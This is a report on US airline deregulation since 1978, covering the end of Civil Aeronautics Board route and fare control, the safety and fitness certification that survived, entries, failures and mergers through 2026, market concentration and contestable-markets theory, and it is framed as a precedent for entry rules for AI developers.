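# US airline deregulation since 1978: new carriers, failures, mergers and safety, and what the record implies for entry rules for AI developers

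## What the government controlled before 1978 and what it gave up

For the forty years before 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between US states, which routes they could serve and what they could charge. Airline deregulation removed those controls, beginning in earnest with the Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978. A different body, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided whether an airline was safe to fly, and it kept that job. The case bears on the current question of whether a company should need permission before it trains or sells the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and, if so, what it should have to show to get it.

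The CAB's powers are called economic regulation, which means government control over which firms may enter a market, which routes they serve and what they charge. Safety certification is a separate requirement that an airline satisfy the FAA about its aircraft, crews, maintenance and manuals, before it starts flying and for as long as it flies. Congress ended most economic regulation but left the safety certification requirements in place.

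### How the Board worked

US passenger airlines grew out of the airmail business. In the 1920s and 1930s the Post Office paid private airlines to carry mail. Starting an airline was fairly cheap, and many small operators competed for the subsidies. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, the economists Borenstein and Rose (2014) describe both officials and airline executives as eager to replace this "chaos" with government coordination, which Congress established in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938.

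From then on, an airline needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from the Board to sell scheduled seats between states. Airlines already flying in 1938 received certificates for their existing routes. Everyone else had to persuade the Board that the public required the new service, and the Board set a very high standard because it had a duty to prevent "destructive competition." When a trunk carrier, as the large national airlines were called, applied for a route that another airline already flew, it had to show that it would not harm that airline. This rule worked against good applicants, since a newcomer with lower fares or better service is more likely to take the incumbent's passengers.

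The Board admitted no new trunk carrier after 1938. Mergers reduced the original sixteen to eleven by the late 1970s, while passenger traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986), a paper from a conservative think tank that favored deregulation, reports that the Board rejected 79 applicants in a row between 1950 and 1974. Individual routes were even more concentrated. Borenstein and Rose report that 23 of the hundred largest city pairs in 1958 were effectively monopolies, with one airline carrying at least 90 percent of the passengers, and that on another 57 two airlines together carried that share. On only two did the three largest airlines together carry less than 90 percent.

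Some defenders of the Board disputed the claim that it had kept new airlines out. *Deregulation and Local Airline Service* (Rasenberger, 1975) lists more than fifty new domestic carriers that the Board had certificated since 1938, including over twenty "local service" airlines for smaller cities, eight cargo airlines, twenty-five charter-type operators and five helicopter lines. Rasenberger was a lawyer, and the article drew on comments he had helped prepare for eight smaller airlines. The count is fair, but most of these firms served niche markets. The Board largely confined the local service airlines to feeder routes where they would not compete with the trunks, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than a tenth of the miles flown by paying passengers on domestic flights. Rasenberger also conceded that a majority of the Board had been hostile to competition in the first half of the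 1970s, though he thought a better Board could fix that without a new law.

The Board also controlled fares, although, as Rasenberger pointed out, it did not prescribe domestic fares until its investigation in the early 1970s. Before then, airlines proposed fares and the Board could refuse them. As a rule, it approved general increases and disallowed discounts, on the ground that a discount hurt competitors or treated passengers unequally. The investigation replaced this case-by-case practice with a formula based on distance, the industry's average costs, a 12 percent return on capital and an assumption that airlines would fill 55 percent of their seats.

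This protection did not make the airlines rich. Since they could not compete on price, they competed with meals, newer aircraft and above all extra flights. An extra flight drew most of its passengers from rival airlines, so the rivals added flights too, and all of them flew emptier planes. By the early 1970s the airlines were selling fewer than half their seats. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines spent the money on still more flights, and costs caught up again. In *Competition in the Airlines*, a panel debate with Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977), John Robson, who chaired the CAB from 1975 to 1977, cited an article in American Airlines' own in-flight magazine reporting that the industry had earned the permitted 12 percent only once in twenty-five years.

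The Board also awarded lucrative routes to financially weak airlines and to airlines that agreed to keep flying unprofitable ones. This kept the industry stable and held down direct subsidies, but each airline's network came to reflect decades of Board decisions more than the cost of flying or where people wanted to go.

### The airlines the Board could not reach

The Board had authority over flights between states but not over airlines that flew only within one state. California and Texas were large enough for such airlines to fly jets between big cities, as Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) did in California and Southwest Airlines did in Texas. State commissions supervised them lightly. California's commission had no power over entry until 1965, and Southwest's president, Lamar Muse, told the 1977 panel that the Texas commissioners "let us run our airline."

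That gave economists a rare chance to compare airlines flying similar aircraft over similar distances under different rules. Michael Levine made the comparison in 1965, and Senator Edward Kennedy updated it twelve years later.

| Year | Fare outside CAB control | Fare under CAB control |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Los Angeles–San Francisco, $11.43 | Boston–Washington, 59 miles longer, $24.65 |
| 1977 | San Diego–San Francisco, 456 miles, $32 | Boston–Washington, 399 miles, $56 |
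| 1977 | Dallas–San Antonio, $15 to $25 | Same route, $41 |
| 1977 | Miami–Orlando, $18 | Same route, $36 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence because each compares fares on the same route, so differences in weather, distance or geography can't explain the gap. The economist Theodore Keeler tested the idea more formally in 1972 by modeling what flights would cost in a competitive market. His estimates came within about 3 percent of the fares that intrastate airlines actually charged. On the regulated routes, his model put 1968 fares between 20 and nearly 100 percent above cost, and the gap generally grew with distance. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later updated and extended Keeler's work at the request of Kennedy's subcommittee in a report titled *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*.

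The regulated airlines offered explanations for the gap. Albert Casey of American Airlines said that the intrastate airlines served no food on their short hops, while American had to provide it on transcontinental flights. By his own figure the food cost about $4, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny Airlines blamed "cut-rate labor" in Texas. Muse replied that he started his pilots at $800 a month, while Allegheny started its own at $750. Kennedy attributed the gap to the number of passengers on each flight. PSA fitted 158 seats into a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, while American fitted 121 into the same plane and filled 55 percent. PSA could therefore spread the cost of a flight over about 95 passengers, compared with about 67 for American.

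Colodny's better argument was that busy routes subsidized quiet ones, so ending that cross-subsidy would raise fares in many places. He said only 32 American routes carried more than a thousand passengers a day. Kennedy answered that investigators had examined several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy. Muse cited the Rio Grande Valley in south Texas, where yearly traffic rose from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976 after Southwest arrived, but that was only one region. The intrastate evidence was strong for short routes with many potential travelers, but Congress could not learn much from it about thin routes or a whole national network.

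### From the hearings to the Act

Kennedy chaired a Senate subcommittee on administrative practice and used it to hold public hearings on the Board. The published record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Civil Aeronautics Board Practices and Procedures* (1975), runs from 6 February to 21 March of that year. Kennedy (1976), in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, counted ten days of hearings and 72 witnesses. The Board responded quickly. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, it set up a review committee that came out for deregulation, and in October 1975 the Ford administration sent the Senate a bill of its own.

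The Board began loosening its rules before Congress acted. Under Robson, it approved discount fares and more charter flights in 1976. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the standard work on regulation, became chairman in 1977 and went much further. The airlines' opposition split and then gave way. Senator Howard Cannon introduced the bill in February 1978, the Senate passed it in April, and both houses approved the final text on 14 October, according to the Library of Congress (2022). President Carter signed it on 24 October.

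The timing of deregulation is harder to explain than the sequence of events suggests. Borenstein and Rose give much of the credit to Kennedy and Kahn, along with inflation and a stagnant economy. But they find no explanation entirely satisfactory, because the federal government was also loosening its regulation of trucking, natural gas and banking around the same time.

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* relaxed the entry test before abolishing it. A new domestic service now had only to be "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity, rather than "required by" it. The Board had to presume that the service met this test, so anyone who objected had to prove otherwise. In each year from 1979 to 1981, an airline could also claim one new route without any argument about need, and could protect one of its own routes from such claims. The Board could no longer reject a fare as too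 high or too low if it was between 50 percent below and 5 percent above a standard level, which Congress pegged to July 1977 fares and adjusted for costs. However, an airline with 70 percent or more of a route's passengers did not gain the freedom to raise fares, and the Board could still stop a cut that it judged predatory.

Congress made these arrangements temporary and set their end in the statute. The Board's control of domestic routes ended on 31 December 1981 and its control of domestic fares on 1 January 1983. The Board closed at the start of 1985. When the statute was signed, 23 airlines had authority to fly scheduled passenger jets: the eleven trunks, eight local service airlines, two in Alaska and two in Hawaii. Jordan's *Airline Entry Following U.S. Deregulation* lists 129 more that began interstate jet service by 2003, including former charter, cargo, commuter and intrastate airlines.

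### What ended and what stayed

People often speak of the airlines as simply "deregulated." The table shows how much narrower the change was.

| Decision | Before the Act | After the CAB closed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the market need another airline? | CAB | Nobody, for domestic service |
| Which domestic routes may an airline fly? | CAB | The airline |
| What may it charge on them? | CAB approves or refuses | The airline |
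| Is the company fit to run an airline? | CAB | Department of Transportation |
| Can it operate safely? | FAA | FAA |
| May foreigners control it? | No | No |
| Who may land at the most crowded airports, and when? | FAA limits on hourly flights | FAA limits on hourly flights |
| May two airlines merge? | CAB | Department of Transportation, then the Justice Department from 1989 |

A new airline still needs two approvals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012) calls them "safety" authority, which comes from the FAA, and "economic" authority, which comes from the office of the Secretary of Transportation. Despite its name, economic authority has little in common with the economic regulation that ended. For domestic service, the Department asks whether the applicant is "fit, willing, and able." According to an FAA checklist for new airlines,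 the applicant must name its key managers, show that it has enough money, present a plan of operations and have resolved any history of safety violations or consumer fraud. The review takes at least four months.

The fitness test still restricts entry, because a poorly financed company can fail it. But the examiner considers only the applicant, whereas under the need test the CAB considered whether the market had room for another airline. An established airline cannot use the fitness test to keep out rivals by showing that it would lose passengers to them. The old law already required fitness, and Congress kept the burden of proof on the applicant. It also made fitness a continuing duty, so the government can suspend or revoke the authority of an airline that stops meeting it. The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* transferred the CAB's remaining powers to the Department of Transportation.

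The FAA issues the safety certificate. By statute, it must first investigate and find that the applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely." With the certificate, it issues operations specifications, which set out the kinds of flying the airline may do and the limits on them. The Department's economic authority has no effect until the FAA has issued both, so even an airline with ample money and good managers cannot carry passengers on the fitness finding alone.

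Two of the other surviving controls limit entry for reasons unrelated to competence. American citizens must hold or control 75 percent of an airline's stock, and two-thirds of its directors must be citizens (Smith and Cox, *Airline Deregulation*). At a few congested airports, a new airline also needs slots, the rights to take off or land in a given hour, which the FAA introduced in 1968 as a temporary measure. "Free entry" after 1978 therefore means only that entrants no longer have to pass the need test.

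In the 1978 Act, Congress named safety as the highest priority in air commerce and declared that the Act should bring "no diminution" of the standard already reached. It ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on how the new law was affecting safety and on how many inspectors the FAA needed. It also told the FAA to write new rules for the small commuter airlines that would take over service to minor cities, so that their passengers would be as safe as those on the big airlines "to the maximum feasible extent."

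The two kinds of regulation may have been less separate in practice than they were in law. During the 1977 debate, when the moderator said everyone surely agreed that safety was the FAA's responsibility, Casey interrupted to disagree. He said airline managements had set standards for training, rest periods and backup equipment far tougher than the FAA's. He had an interest in saying so, because he headed an airline that the CAB protected. But if he was right, part of the safety of American flying came from spending that no federal rule required, and an airline under pressure from cheaper rivals could cut that spending and still meet every FAA standard.

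## The airlines that entered, failed and merged, 1978 to 2026

Airlines started using their new freedom within weeks of the Act. Many new carriers entered until about 1985, and then came a shakeout, in which many firms failed or merged. A smaller surge of entry followed in the mid-1990s. After 2001 the largest airlines had a series of bankruptcies and then merged with one another, and since 2016 very few new airlines have started. All sides of the deregulation debate accept this outline. They disagree about what it means and sometimes about the numbers. For example, one published count of new airlines is almost four times another.

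### The first entrants, 1979 to 1985

Companies that already ran an airline could enter interstate service fastest. Southwest, PSA and Air Florida, which had each flown within a single state, began crossing state lines, and charter companies such as World Airways and Capitol Air began selling scheduled seats. The charter companies struggled. *US Airlines Genealogies*, a page about them on the hobbyist history site Yesterday's Airlines, calls the switch "a tough route to success."

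Entirely new airlines took a little longer to appear. Midway Airlines opened in the autumn of 1979 with three jets at Chicago's older airport, which the big carriers had largely abandoned for O'Hare. New York Air followed in 1980, People Express in 1981 and America West in 1983. Lamar Muse, who had left Southwest, founded Muse Air with his son in 1981, and Southwest bought it four years later. By 1984, according to Borenstein and Rose, 47 new entrants, including the former intrastate and charter airlines, had joined the 23 airlines that held jet authority when Congress passed the Act.

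According to Yesterday's Airlines' *US Airline Genealogies*, most of the startups on its list flew a few aircraft for a couple of years and never made a profit. Several, including Air One, McClain and Regent Air, tried to sell comfort instead of low fares, but none of those lasted either.

Meanwhile the established airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, airports where one airline gathers passengers from many cities and transfers them to connecting flights. Borenstein and Rose call this shift perhaps the least expected result of deregulation. Hubs appealed to airlines because a few routes could serve many pairs of cities. An airline that connects ten outlying cities to a hub flies ten routes but can sell tickets between 55 pairs of cities, of which ten include the hub and 45 connect through it. Adding an eleventh outlying city creates eleven more pairs. Each new route is worth more at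 a bigger hub, so large airlines had a reason to grow that a newcomer with three aircraft and a few routes did not.

### Braniff, Air Florida and Continental

Braniff, a trunk carrier based in Dallas, expanded the most dramatically under the new law and was the first big airline to fail under it. On 15 December 1978 it began serving 16 new cities and 32 new routes. Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978* attributes the expansion to Braniff's belief that deregulation would not last, and lists the "landgrab" among the major causes of its failure. The site is not a scholarly source, but the reasoning is plausible. Airlines had kept their existing routes when regulation began in 1938, so an airline that expected the Board's powers to return would want to be on as many routes as possible when they did.

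Braniff opened dozens of new routes just before fuel prices soared, interest rates climbed and the economy went into recession. New routes usually lose money until passengers get used to them, and Braniff lost roughly $290 million over 1980 and 1981. In February 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American, telephoned Howard Putnam, whom Braniff had hired from Southwest to save the company, and proposed that both airlines raise their fares. Putnam recorded the call, and the Justice Department later sued American and Crandall over it. Braniff stopped flying on 12 May 1982 and filed for bankruptcy the next day. New owners revived the name in 1984 with a much smaller airline, which failed in 1989.

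Air Florida repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. It started as an intrastate airline, expanded up the East Coast and then to the Caribbean and Europe, and collapsed in July 1984. Midway bought what was left. *DOT International Aviation Decisions* (Roberts, 1985), a White House memo from August of that year, mentions the deal because the president still reviewed international route decisions.

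Continental went bankrupt in September 1983 but survived. Frank Lorenzo, whose Texas Air holding company had taken control of the airline, put it into Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court holds off its creditors. Continental laid off about 12,000 people, then resumed a reduced schedule within days, paying the workers it rehired about half their old wages. A bankruptcy filing is therefore not a reliable sign that an airline disappeared. US airlines filed 83 Chapter 11 cases in the decade after deregulation and 46 more in the 1990s. Only eleven of these became formal liquidations under Chapter 7, although other bankrupt airlines stopped flying or sold themselves without a Chapter 7 liquidation.

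### People Express, 1980 to 1987

People Express was founded and sold in under seven years, and for most of that time it looked like the best argument for the new law. Donald Burr, a former president of Texas International, founded it in 1980 with several colleagues and sold shares to the public before it had carried a passenger. On 30 April 1981 it began flying three used Boeing 737s from Newark, New Jersey, to Buffalo, Columbus and Norfolk. Newark had an underused terminal and, unlike nearby LaGuardia and Kennedy, no slot limits.

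People Express cut costs in ways that other airlines had barely tried. It removed galleys to fit more seats. Passengers bought their tickets on board and paid extra for coffee and for each checked bag. Employees rotated among jobs and had to own company shares, which made modest salaries easier to accept while the share price was rising. When air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981 and the government cut flights at busy airports, People Express flew its idle aircraft between smaller cities and Florida.

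It grew very fast. The table gives approximate figures.

| Year | Scale of the business | Financial position |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Three aircraft at the start of service | Loss in its first, partial year |
| 1982 | First full year of flying | Revenue of about $140 million and a small profit |
| 1984 | Coast-to-coast flights, and 747s to London since 1983 | Revenue of nearly $600 million, profit under $2 million |
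| 1985 | More than seventy aircraft, not counting Frontier's | Revenue of nearly $1 billion and a loss; about $300 million spent on Frontier |
| 1986 | Frontier shuts down in August; sale agreed in September | Loss of more than $130 million in the first six months |

The 1984 row shows that the airline was already vulnerable. Its revenue had roughly quadrupled in two years, but almost none of it became profit, so the airline had to pay for its aircraft with new shares and debt. It also had little money in reserve if a rival found a way to match its fares.

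In January 1985, American found a way to compete with People Express's low fares while still charging most business travelers more. Suppose an airline usually sells 100 of the 150 seats on a flight to business travelers at a high fare. Filling the other 50 costs very little, so the airline can sell them at almost any price, provided the business travelers cannot buy them too. American offered a limited number of seats at fares close to those of People Express and required passengers to book in advance, which few business travelers could do. People Express had to cover the cost of the entire flight from its low fares, and its simple reservation system could not divide up a cabin this way. Borenstein and Rose cite American's estimate that the technique, known as yield management, was adding about $500 million a year to its revenue by the early 1990s, or roughly 5 percent.

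Late in 1985 People Express bought Frontier, a former local service airline in Denver with union contracts, hot meals and many business customers. Burr wanted a second hub. But United and Continental both had hubs in Denver and matched Frontier's new lower fares. Frontier's old customers also disliked the loss of service. People Express also bought two commuter airlines, Britt and Provincetown-Boston. By the summer of 1986 it was trying to sell Frontier to United for $146 million. The sale fell through when United and its pilots could not agree on how to bring in Frontier's pilots, and Frontier shut down on 24 August.

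Texas Air agreed the following month to buy People Express for about $125 million in securities, less than half of what People Express had paid for Frontier ten months earlier. People Express's flights took Continental's name in February 1987. The company's pace of growth, its purchase of Frontier and American's fares are all plausible causes of its failure. All three problems became critical within about a year of one another, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each one mattered.

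### The shakeout, 1985 to 1991

The sale of People Express was one of many exits from the industry. Borenstein and Rose count 48 airlines that left between 1984 and 1987. Only seven of the carriers that had begun interstate service by 1984 were still operating in 1990.

North Central and Southern merged in 1979 to form Republic. In 1980, Republic bought Hughes Airwest and Pan Am took over National. A larger wave of mergers followed in 1986 and 1987. The table lists the main mergers from then until 2026, with the airline whose name survived on the left.

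| Year | Surviving airline or owner | Airline absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Northwest | Republic |
| 1986 | TWA | Ozark |
| 1986 | Texas Air (Continental's owner) | Eastern, People Express |
| 1987 | Delta | Western |
| 1987 | American | AirCal |
| 1987 | USAir | PSA, Piedmont |
| 2001 | American | TWA |
| 2005 | US Airways | America West |
| 2008 | Delta | Northwest |
| 2010 | United | Continental |
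| 2011 | Southwest | AirTran |
| 2013 | American | US Airways |
| 2016 | Alaska | Virgin America |
| 2024 | Alaska | Hawaiian |
| 2026 | Allegiant | Sun Country |

USAir, formerly Allegheny, bought PSA in 1987. USAir's chairman, Edwin Colodny, had argued against deregulation in the 1977 debate, when reformers cited PSA as proof that it would work.

Three more well-known airlines shut down in 1991. Eastern, a trunk carrier, had been in bankruptcy since a strike in March 1989 and stopped flying in January 1991. Midway, the first of the new airlines, had bought and then resold Eastern's Philadelphia operation. It closed in November after Northwest backed out of a plan to buy it. Pan Am, also a trunk carrier, closed in December after years of selling its best international routes to raise cash, first across the Pacific and then across the Atlantic. A recession and the jump in fuel prices during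 the Gulf crisis hurt all three airlines.

### A second surge, JetBlue and the bankruptcies

The failures left idle aircraft and unemployed crews, which made it cheap to start an airline again. Borenstein and Rose count 18 new independent entrants between 1993 and 1995. One of them, ValuJet, grew faster than People Express had until it had a fatal crash in 1996. It then merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran. Another entrant revived the Frontier name in Denver. Only these two of the 18 were still flying through 2012, and by then Southwest was absorbing AirTran.

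JetBlue began flying from New York's Kennedy airport in February 2000, with a fleet of new aircraft and far more capital than most earlier startups. Its founder, David Neeleman, had helped build Morris Air, a Utah airline that Southwest bought in 1993. JetBlue was profitable in the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when most large airlines were losing money.

American bought TWA out of its third bankruptcy in early 2001. US Airways filed for Chapter 11 in 2002 and again in 2004, United in December 2002, Delta and Northwest on the same day in September 2005, and American in 2011. Borenstein and Rose found that, of the six airlines that each carried at least 5 percent of domestic traffic in 2011, only Southwest had never been through bankruptcy. Most of the others kept flying during bankruptcy with little disruption. In 2011, six of the 23 airlines that had held jet authority in 1978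 still served the domestic market, and together they had 59 percent of it.

### Large mergers and few new airlines, 2005 to 2026

Between 2005 and 2013, five mergers turned nine airlines into the four that now dominate: American, Delta, United and Southwest. US Airways appears in the table twice because America West bought it out of bankruptcy in 2005 and took its name, and the combined airline then merged with American. America West and Southwest were the only airlines from the first group of entrants to last into the 2010s.

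The Department of Transportation's *List of Carriers that Operated Aircraft with 30 or More Seats (2014)* puts 14 airlines in its largest class, "majors." Three of them, Envoy, ExpressJet and SkyWest, mainly flew regional jets for bigger airlines. The other eleven sold their own tickets, and seven of those are left. US Airways already had the same owner as American, Alaska has since bought Virgin America and Hawaiian, and Spirit has closed.

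Few new airlines have replaced them. Avelo and Breeze both started in the spring of 2021. Andrew Levy, who founded Avelo, had co-founded Allegiant and later served as United's chief financial officer, and Breeze was Neeleman's latest airline. Levy bought a small charter company, raised $125 million and promised to grow "at a measured pace," according to Air Freight News' *Former United CFO raises $125 million for startup US airline*. These founders were more experienced and better funded than the entrants of the early 1980s, though that partly reflects who can raise money for an airline after forty years of failures.

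Spirit began as a charter company and became the country's best-known seller of very cheap seats. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2024, emerged in March 2025, filed again that August and shut down on 2 May 2026. In the same year, Allegiant completed its purchase of Sun Country, another former charter airline. *As Allegiant and Sun Country embark on a new chapter*, from the aviation research firm CAPA, presents the deal as the start of a new kind of consolidation, among airlines that serve niche markets.

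More mergers may follow. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, proposed one to American earlier in 2026, but American turned him down. *United CEO Still Keen on Merger Prospects* (Vasile, 2026) reports that in November Kirby still thought two of the three biggest airlines could get government approval to merge. *ABD Havayolu Şirketleri Sayısı Azalıyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report from the end of that month, described both JetBlue and Frontier as in financial difficulty.

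### Why the counts disagree

In July 2004 *The Economist* wrote that deregulation had created 34 new US airlines and that 32 of them "soon went bust." Jordan published his list of 129 new airlines the following year, partly to correct that claim. He counted airlines that began interstate scheduled passenger service with jets between 1979 and 2003, and checked this against the traffic and financial reports that airlines had to file with the government. The count may be slightly low because it could miss airlines that failed before filing a report.

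Jordan separates the newly founded companies on the list from the older charter, cargo, commuter and intrastate airlines, and the independent airlines from those affiliated with a larger carrier. The first distinction matters for cases like Southwest, which was new to interstate travelers in 1979 but had been flying in Texas since 1971. The second matters because a jet subsidiary that feeds passengers to its parent's hub may count as a new airline without adding any competition.

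Other counts use different definitions. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) lists about 250 scheduled airlines in 1978 and about 325 in 1985, with the number of aircraft rising from 3,640 to 4,470. These totals include airlines under Part 121, the federal safety rules for aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Part 135, the rules for smaller ones. A third pair of figures shows large jet carriers increasing from 60 to 148 over the same years. That is too many to be scheduled passenger airlines alone, because the 23 airlines of 1978 and the 47 entrants by 1984 would total only 70 even if none had failed. The figure probably includes charter and cargo companies. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Profile* uses another definition, based on the certificates airlines hold.

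| Count | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 34 created after deregulation | "Newcomers," with no definition |
| Jordan | 129 started, 1979–2003 | All new interstate scheduled jet service, including existing companies and affiliates |
| Borenstein and Rose | 47 started by 1984 | New interstate jet airlines, including former intrastate carriers |
| Borenstein and Rose | 18 started, 1993–95 | Independent new airlines only |
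| GAO | About 250 in 1978, 325 in 1985 | Scheduled airlines of every size operating at the time |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | 66 in 1980, 59 in 1990, 90 in 1996, 65 in 2003 | Certificated carriers operating in that year |

Some of these figures count the airlines that started, and others count the airlines in business at one moment. If 60 airlines start and 60 close, the first count rises by 60 and the second does not change. The 75 additional airlines in the GAO figures are the net increase after several years of failures, so more than 75 must have started.

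The failure rates have a similar problem. *The Economist*'s numbers imply that 94 percent failed, and *The post September 11 generation* (2004), in the trade newsletter Aviation Strategy, repeats an estimate of around 97 percent. The figures in Borenstein and Rose work out at about 85 percent of the first group gone by 1990 and 96 percent by the early 2010s. But "gone" includes companies that other airlines bought while they were still flying. PSA's owners sold a working airline to USAir, and AirTran's sold one to Southwest, whereas Braniff's aircraft sat idle in Dallas. The rate also rises over time. The great majority of entrants did not survive as independent airlines, but a claim that 97 percent "failed" is unclear without a date and a definition of failure.

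### Concentration nationally and on each route

The biggest airlines' share of passenger revenue fell at first and then rose well above its starting point. The table shows the share for each group.

| Year | Five largest | Ten largest | Fifteen largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 60% | 84% | 93% |
| 1985 | 54% | 82% | 90% |
| 1987 | 69% | 94% | 98% |
| 1989 | 69% | 95% | 99% |

The fifth-largest airline cannot have had more than a fifth of the top five's combined share, so these figures imply that the four largest held between 48 and 60 percent in 1978, and between 43 and 54 percent at the low point in 1985. *Airline consolidation now rules the skies. Has it been good for passengers?* (Rose, NPR, 2026) puts their current share at roughly three-quarters, and Kalaycı puts it at about 80 percent. News reports rarely specify whether they are counting passengers, miles or revenue, which may account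 for the difference between these two estimates but can't account for the rise since 1978.

The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025) objects to grouping the "Big Four" together, because Southwest runs a different business from the other three and for decades did the most to push their fares down. That is a fair point about how the four behave, but it doesn't change their combined market share.

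However, competition increased on individual routes, which matters to travelers because they can choose only among the airlines that sell the trip they want. In 1977 almost half of all passengers flew on an airline that carried at least 70 percent of the traffic on their route. By 1987 about a fifth did, and the Heritage Foundation's *Status Report* found the share almost unchanged in late 1988.

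Economists usually measure concentration on a route with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the airlines' shares. A monopoly scores 1, two equal airlines score 0.5 and four equal airlines score 0.25. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average for US routes was about 0.55 in 1980, 0.41 in 1986 and about 0.46 from 2008 to 2011, which is roughly equivalent to 1.8, 2.4 and 2.2 equal-sized airlines per route.

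The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a made-up example, ten airlines of equal size each have a monopoly on one route. The four largest have 40 percent of the national market, and every route scores 1. Mergers then reduce the ten airlines to five, each with an equal share of every route. The four largest now have 80 percent of the national market, but every route scores only 0.2 because passengers can choose among five airlines instead of one.

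The CAB's system of protected routes was closer to the first situation. After 1978 the airlines moved onto each other's routes. Hubs increased competition, especially on long trips, because a passenger crossing the country could connect through any of several airlines' hubs. The Transportation Research Board's *Airline Competition at Hub Airports and Complaints of Unfair Conduct* (1999) found that slightly more than half of long-distance travelers in 1997 had at least three effective competitors. On trips under 1,000 miles, where few people want to change planes, only about a quarter of travelers did.

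The mergers of the 1980s also raised concentration more nationally than on individual routes. From 1986 to 1987, the revenue share of the five largest airlines rose by twelve percentage points, while the share of passengers on routes where their airline had at least 70 percent of the traffic rose by only four. Delta and Western, for example, flew mostly in different parts of the country, so their merger created a much bigger airline but removed a competitor from relatively few routes. Other mergers reduced local competition more. Northwest and Republic both had hubs in Minneapolis, and TWA and Ozark both had hubs in St. Louis, so travelers in those cities lost one of their two main choices.

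Route competition also declined slightly in the 1990s, when there were no mergers on that scale. The Transportation Research Board found that the share of travel on routes with three or more effective competitors fell from 39 percent in 1992 to 35 percent in 1997. Such figures depend on how competitors are defined. The Department of Transportation counts an airline as a competitor if it has at least 5 percent of a route's traffic, according to ITIF, and raising the threshold to 10 percent lowers the number of competitors per route.

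The averages in Borenstein and Rose stop in 2011, before American merged with US Airways, Alaska bought two rivals and Spirit closed, so they do not describe routes in 2026. The effect of Spirit's closure on route concentration depends largely on which airlines take over its routes. Borenstein and Rose found that in earlier bankruptcies, other airlines generally moved quickly into the markets a failing airline gave up.

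## The view that free entry protects passengers even when few airlines remain

The economists behind deregulation argued that even a single airline on a route would keep its fares close to cost if other airlines could easily enter. On this view, the rise in national concentration after 1985 matters less than whether an airline with a spare aircraft can start flying wherever fares are too high.

Kahn (1979) argued in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World* that prices should equal marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and that competition is the best way to achieve this wherever technology allows it. He thought competition was mostly infeasible for traditional public utilities but feasible for airlines.

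Many routes have too few passengers for two airlines. Larger aircraft cost much less per seat, so one airline flying a big jet can be cheaper than two flying small ones. *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation* (Bailey and Panzar, 1981) put the cost of a 500-mile flight with three-quarters of the seats filled at $61 per passenger on a 56-seat propeller aircraft and $42 on a 130-seat Boeing 737. In January 1980, 1,161 of the 1,686 nonstop routes flown by trunk and local service airlines had only one such airline. A market that one firm can serve most cheaply is called a natural monopoly, which is a standard reason for regulating prices. Bailey, who sat on the CAB with Kahn, and Panzar, an economist at Bell Laboratories, needed to explain why it was not a good reason to regulate air fares.

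### The theory of contestable markets

Their explanation was that airline routes were contestable. In *Contestable Markets*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Baumol (1982) defined a contestable market as one with absolutely free entry and absolutely costless exit. Entry is free in this sense if a newcomer can produce at the same cost as the incumbent and customers think its product is as good. Exit is costless if a departing firm can recover everything it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear on its equipment. Money it cannot recover is a sunk cost. The newcomer must also be able to make its sales before the incumbent changes its price.

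If an airline's fare is higher than its average cost per ticket, including a normal return for its investors, a rival with the same costs can charge slightly less, sell the same number of tickets and make a profit. When the incumbent cuts its fare, the rival leaves without a loss. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. Because a fare above average cost attracts such entry and a fare below it loses money, only a fare equal to average cost can last, even if a single airline serves the market.

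With two or more sellers the result is stronger, because price must then equal marginal cost. If the fare is higher than the cost of carrying one more passenger, an entrant can take all of one airline's customers and a few of another's, and profit from the extra ones. In theory, therefore, two airlines can be enough for a fully efficient market.

In a hypothetical example, an airline runs one flight a day on a route, with 100 passengers. The flight costs $10,000, including a normal return, or $100 per passenger. The airline charges $130 and makes an extra $3,000 a day. A rival with an identical aircraft offers the flight for $125, takes all the passengers and makes an extra $2,500 a day. If the incumbent needs two weeks to respond, the rival earns $35,000 and then moves its aircraft elsewhere. The incumbent can prevent this only by charging $100 from the start.

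Now suppose the rival must spend $50,000 on advertising and airport setup, and gets none of it back when it leaves. Two weeks of profit no longer cover the cost of entry, so the rival stays away and the incumbent can keep charging $130. In general, if entry involves a sunk cost of *S* and the incumbent takes *T* days to respond, the incumbent can charge up to *S/(qT)* above average cost without attracting a hit-and-run rival. That margin is about $36 in this example, but it rises to $500 if the incumbent can respond in a single day, which is more than most passengers would pay. The theory's conclusion therefore depends heavily on sunk costs being close to zero, especially when incumbents can change their prices quickly.

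### Why airlines seemed to fit the theory

An airline can move its aircraft to another route the next morning if business disappoints, but a railway cannot move a line it has built. Kahn's phrase for this was "marginal costs with wings," as the economics site Econlib recalled in an obituary. Bailey and Panzar noted that aircraft were the largest part of an airline's capital and came in every size from 6 seats to 500. Cities, rather than airlines, paid for the runways and terminals.

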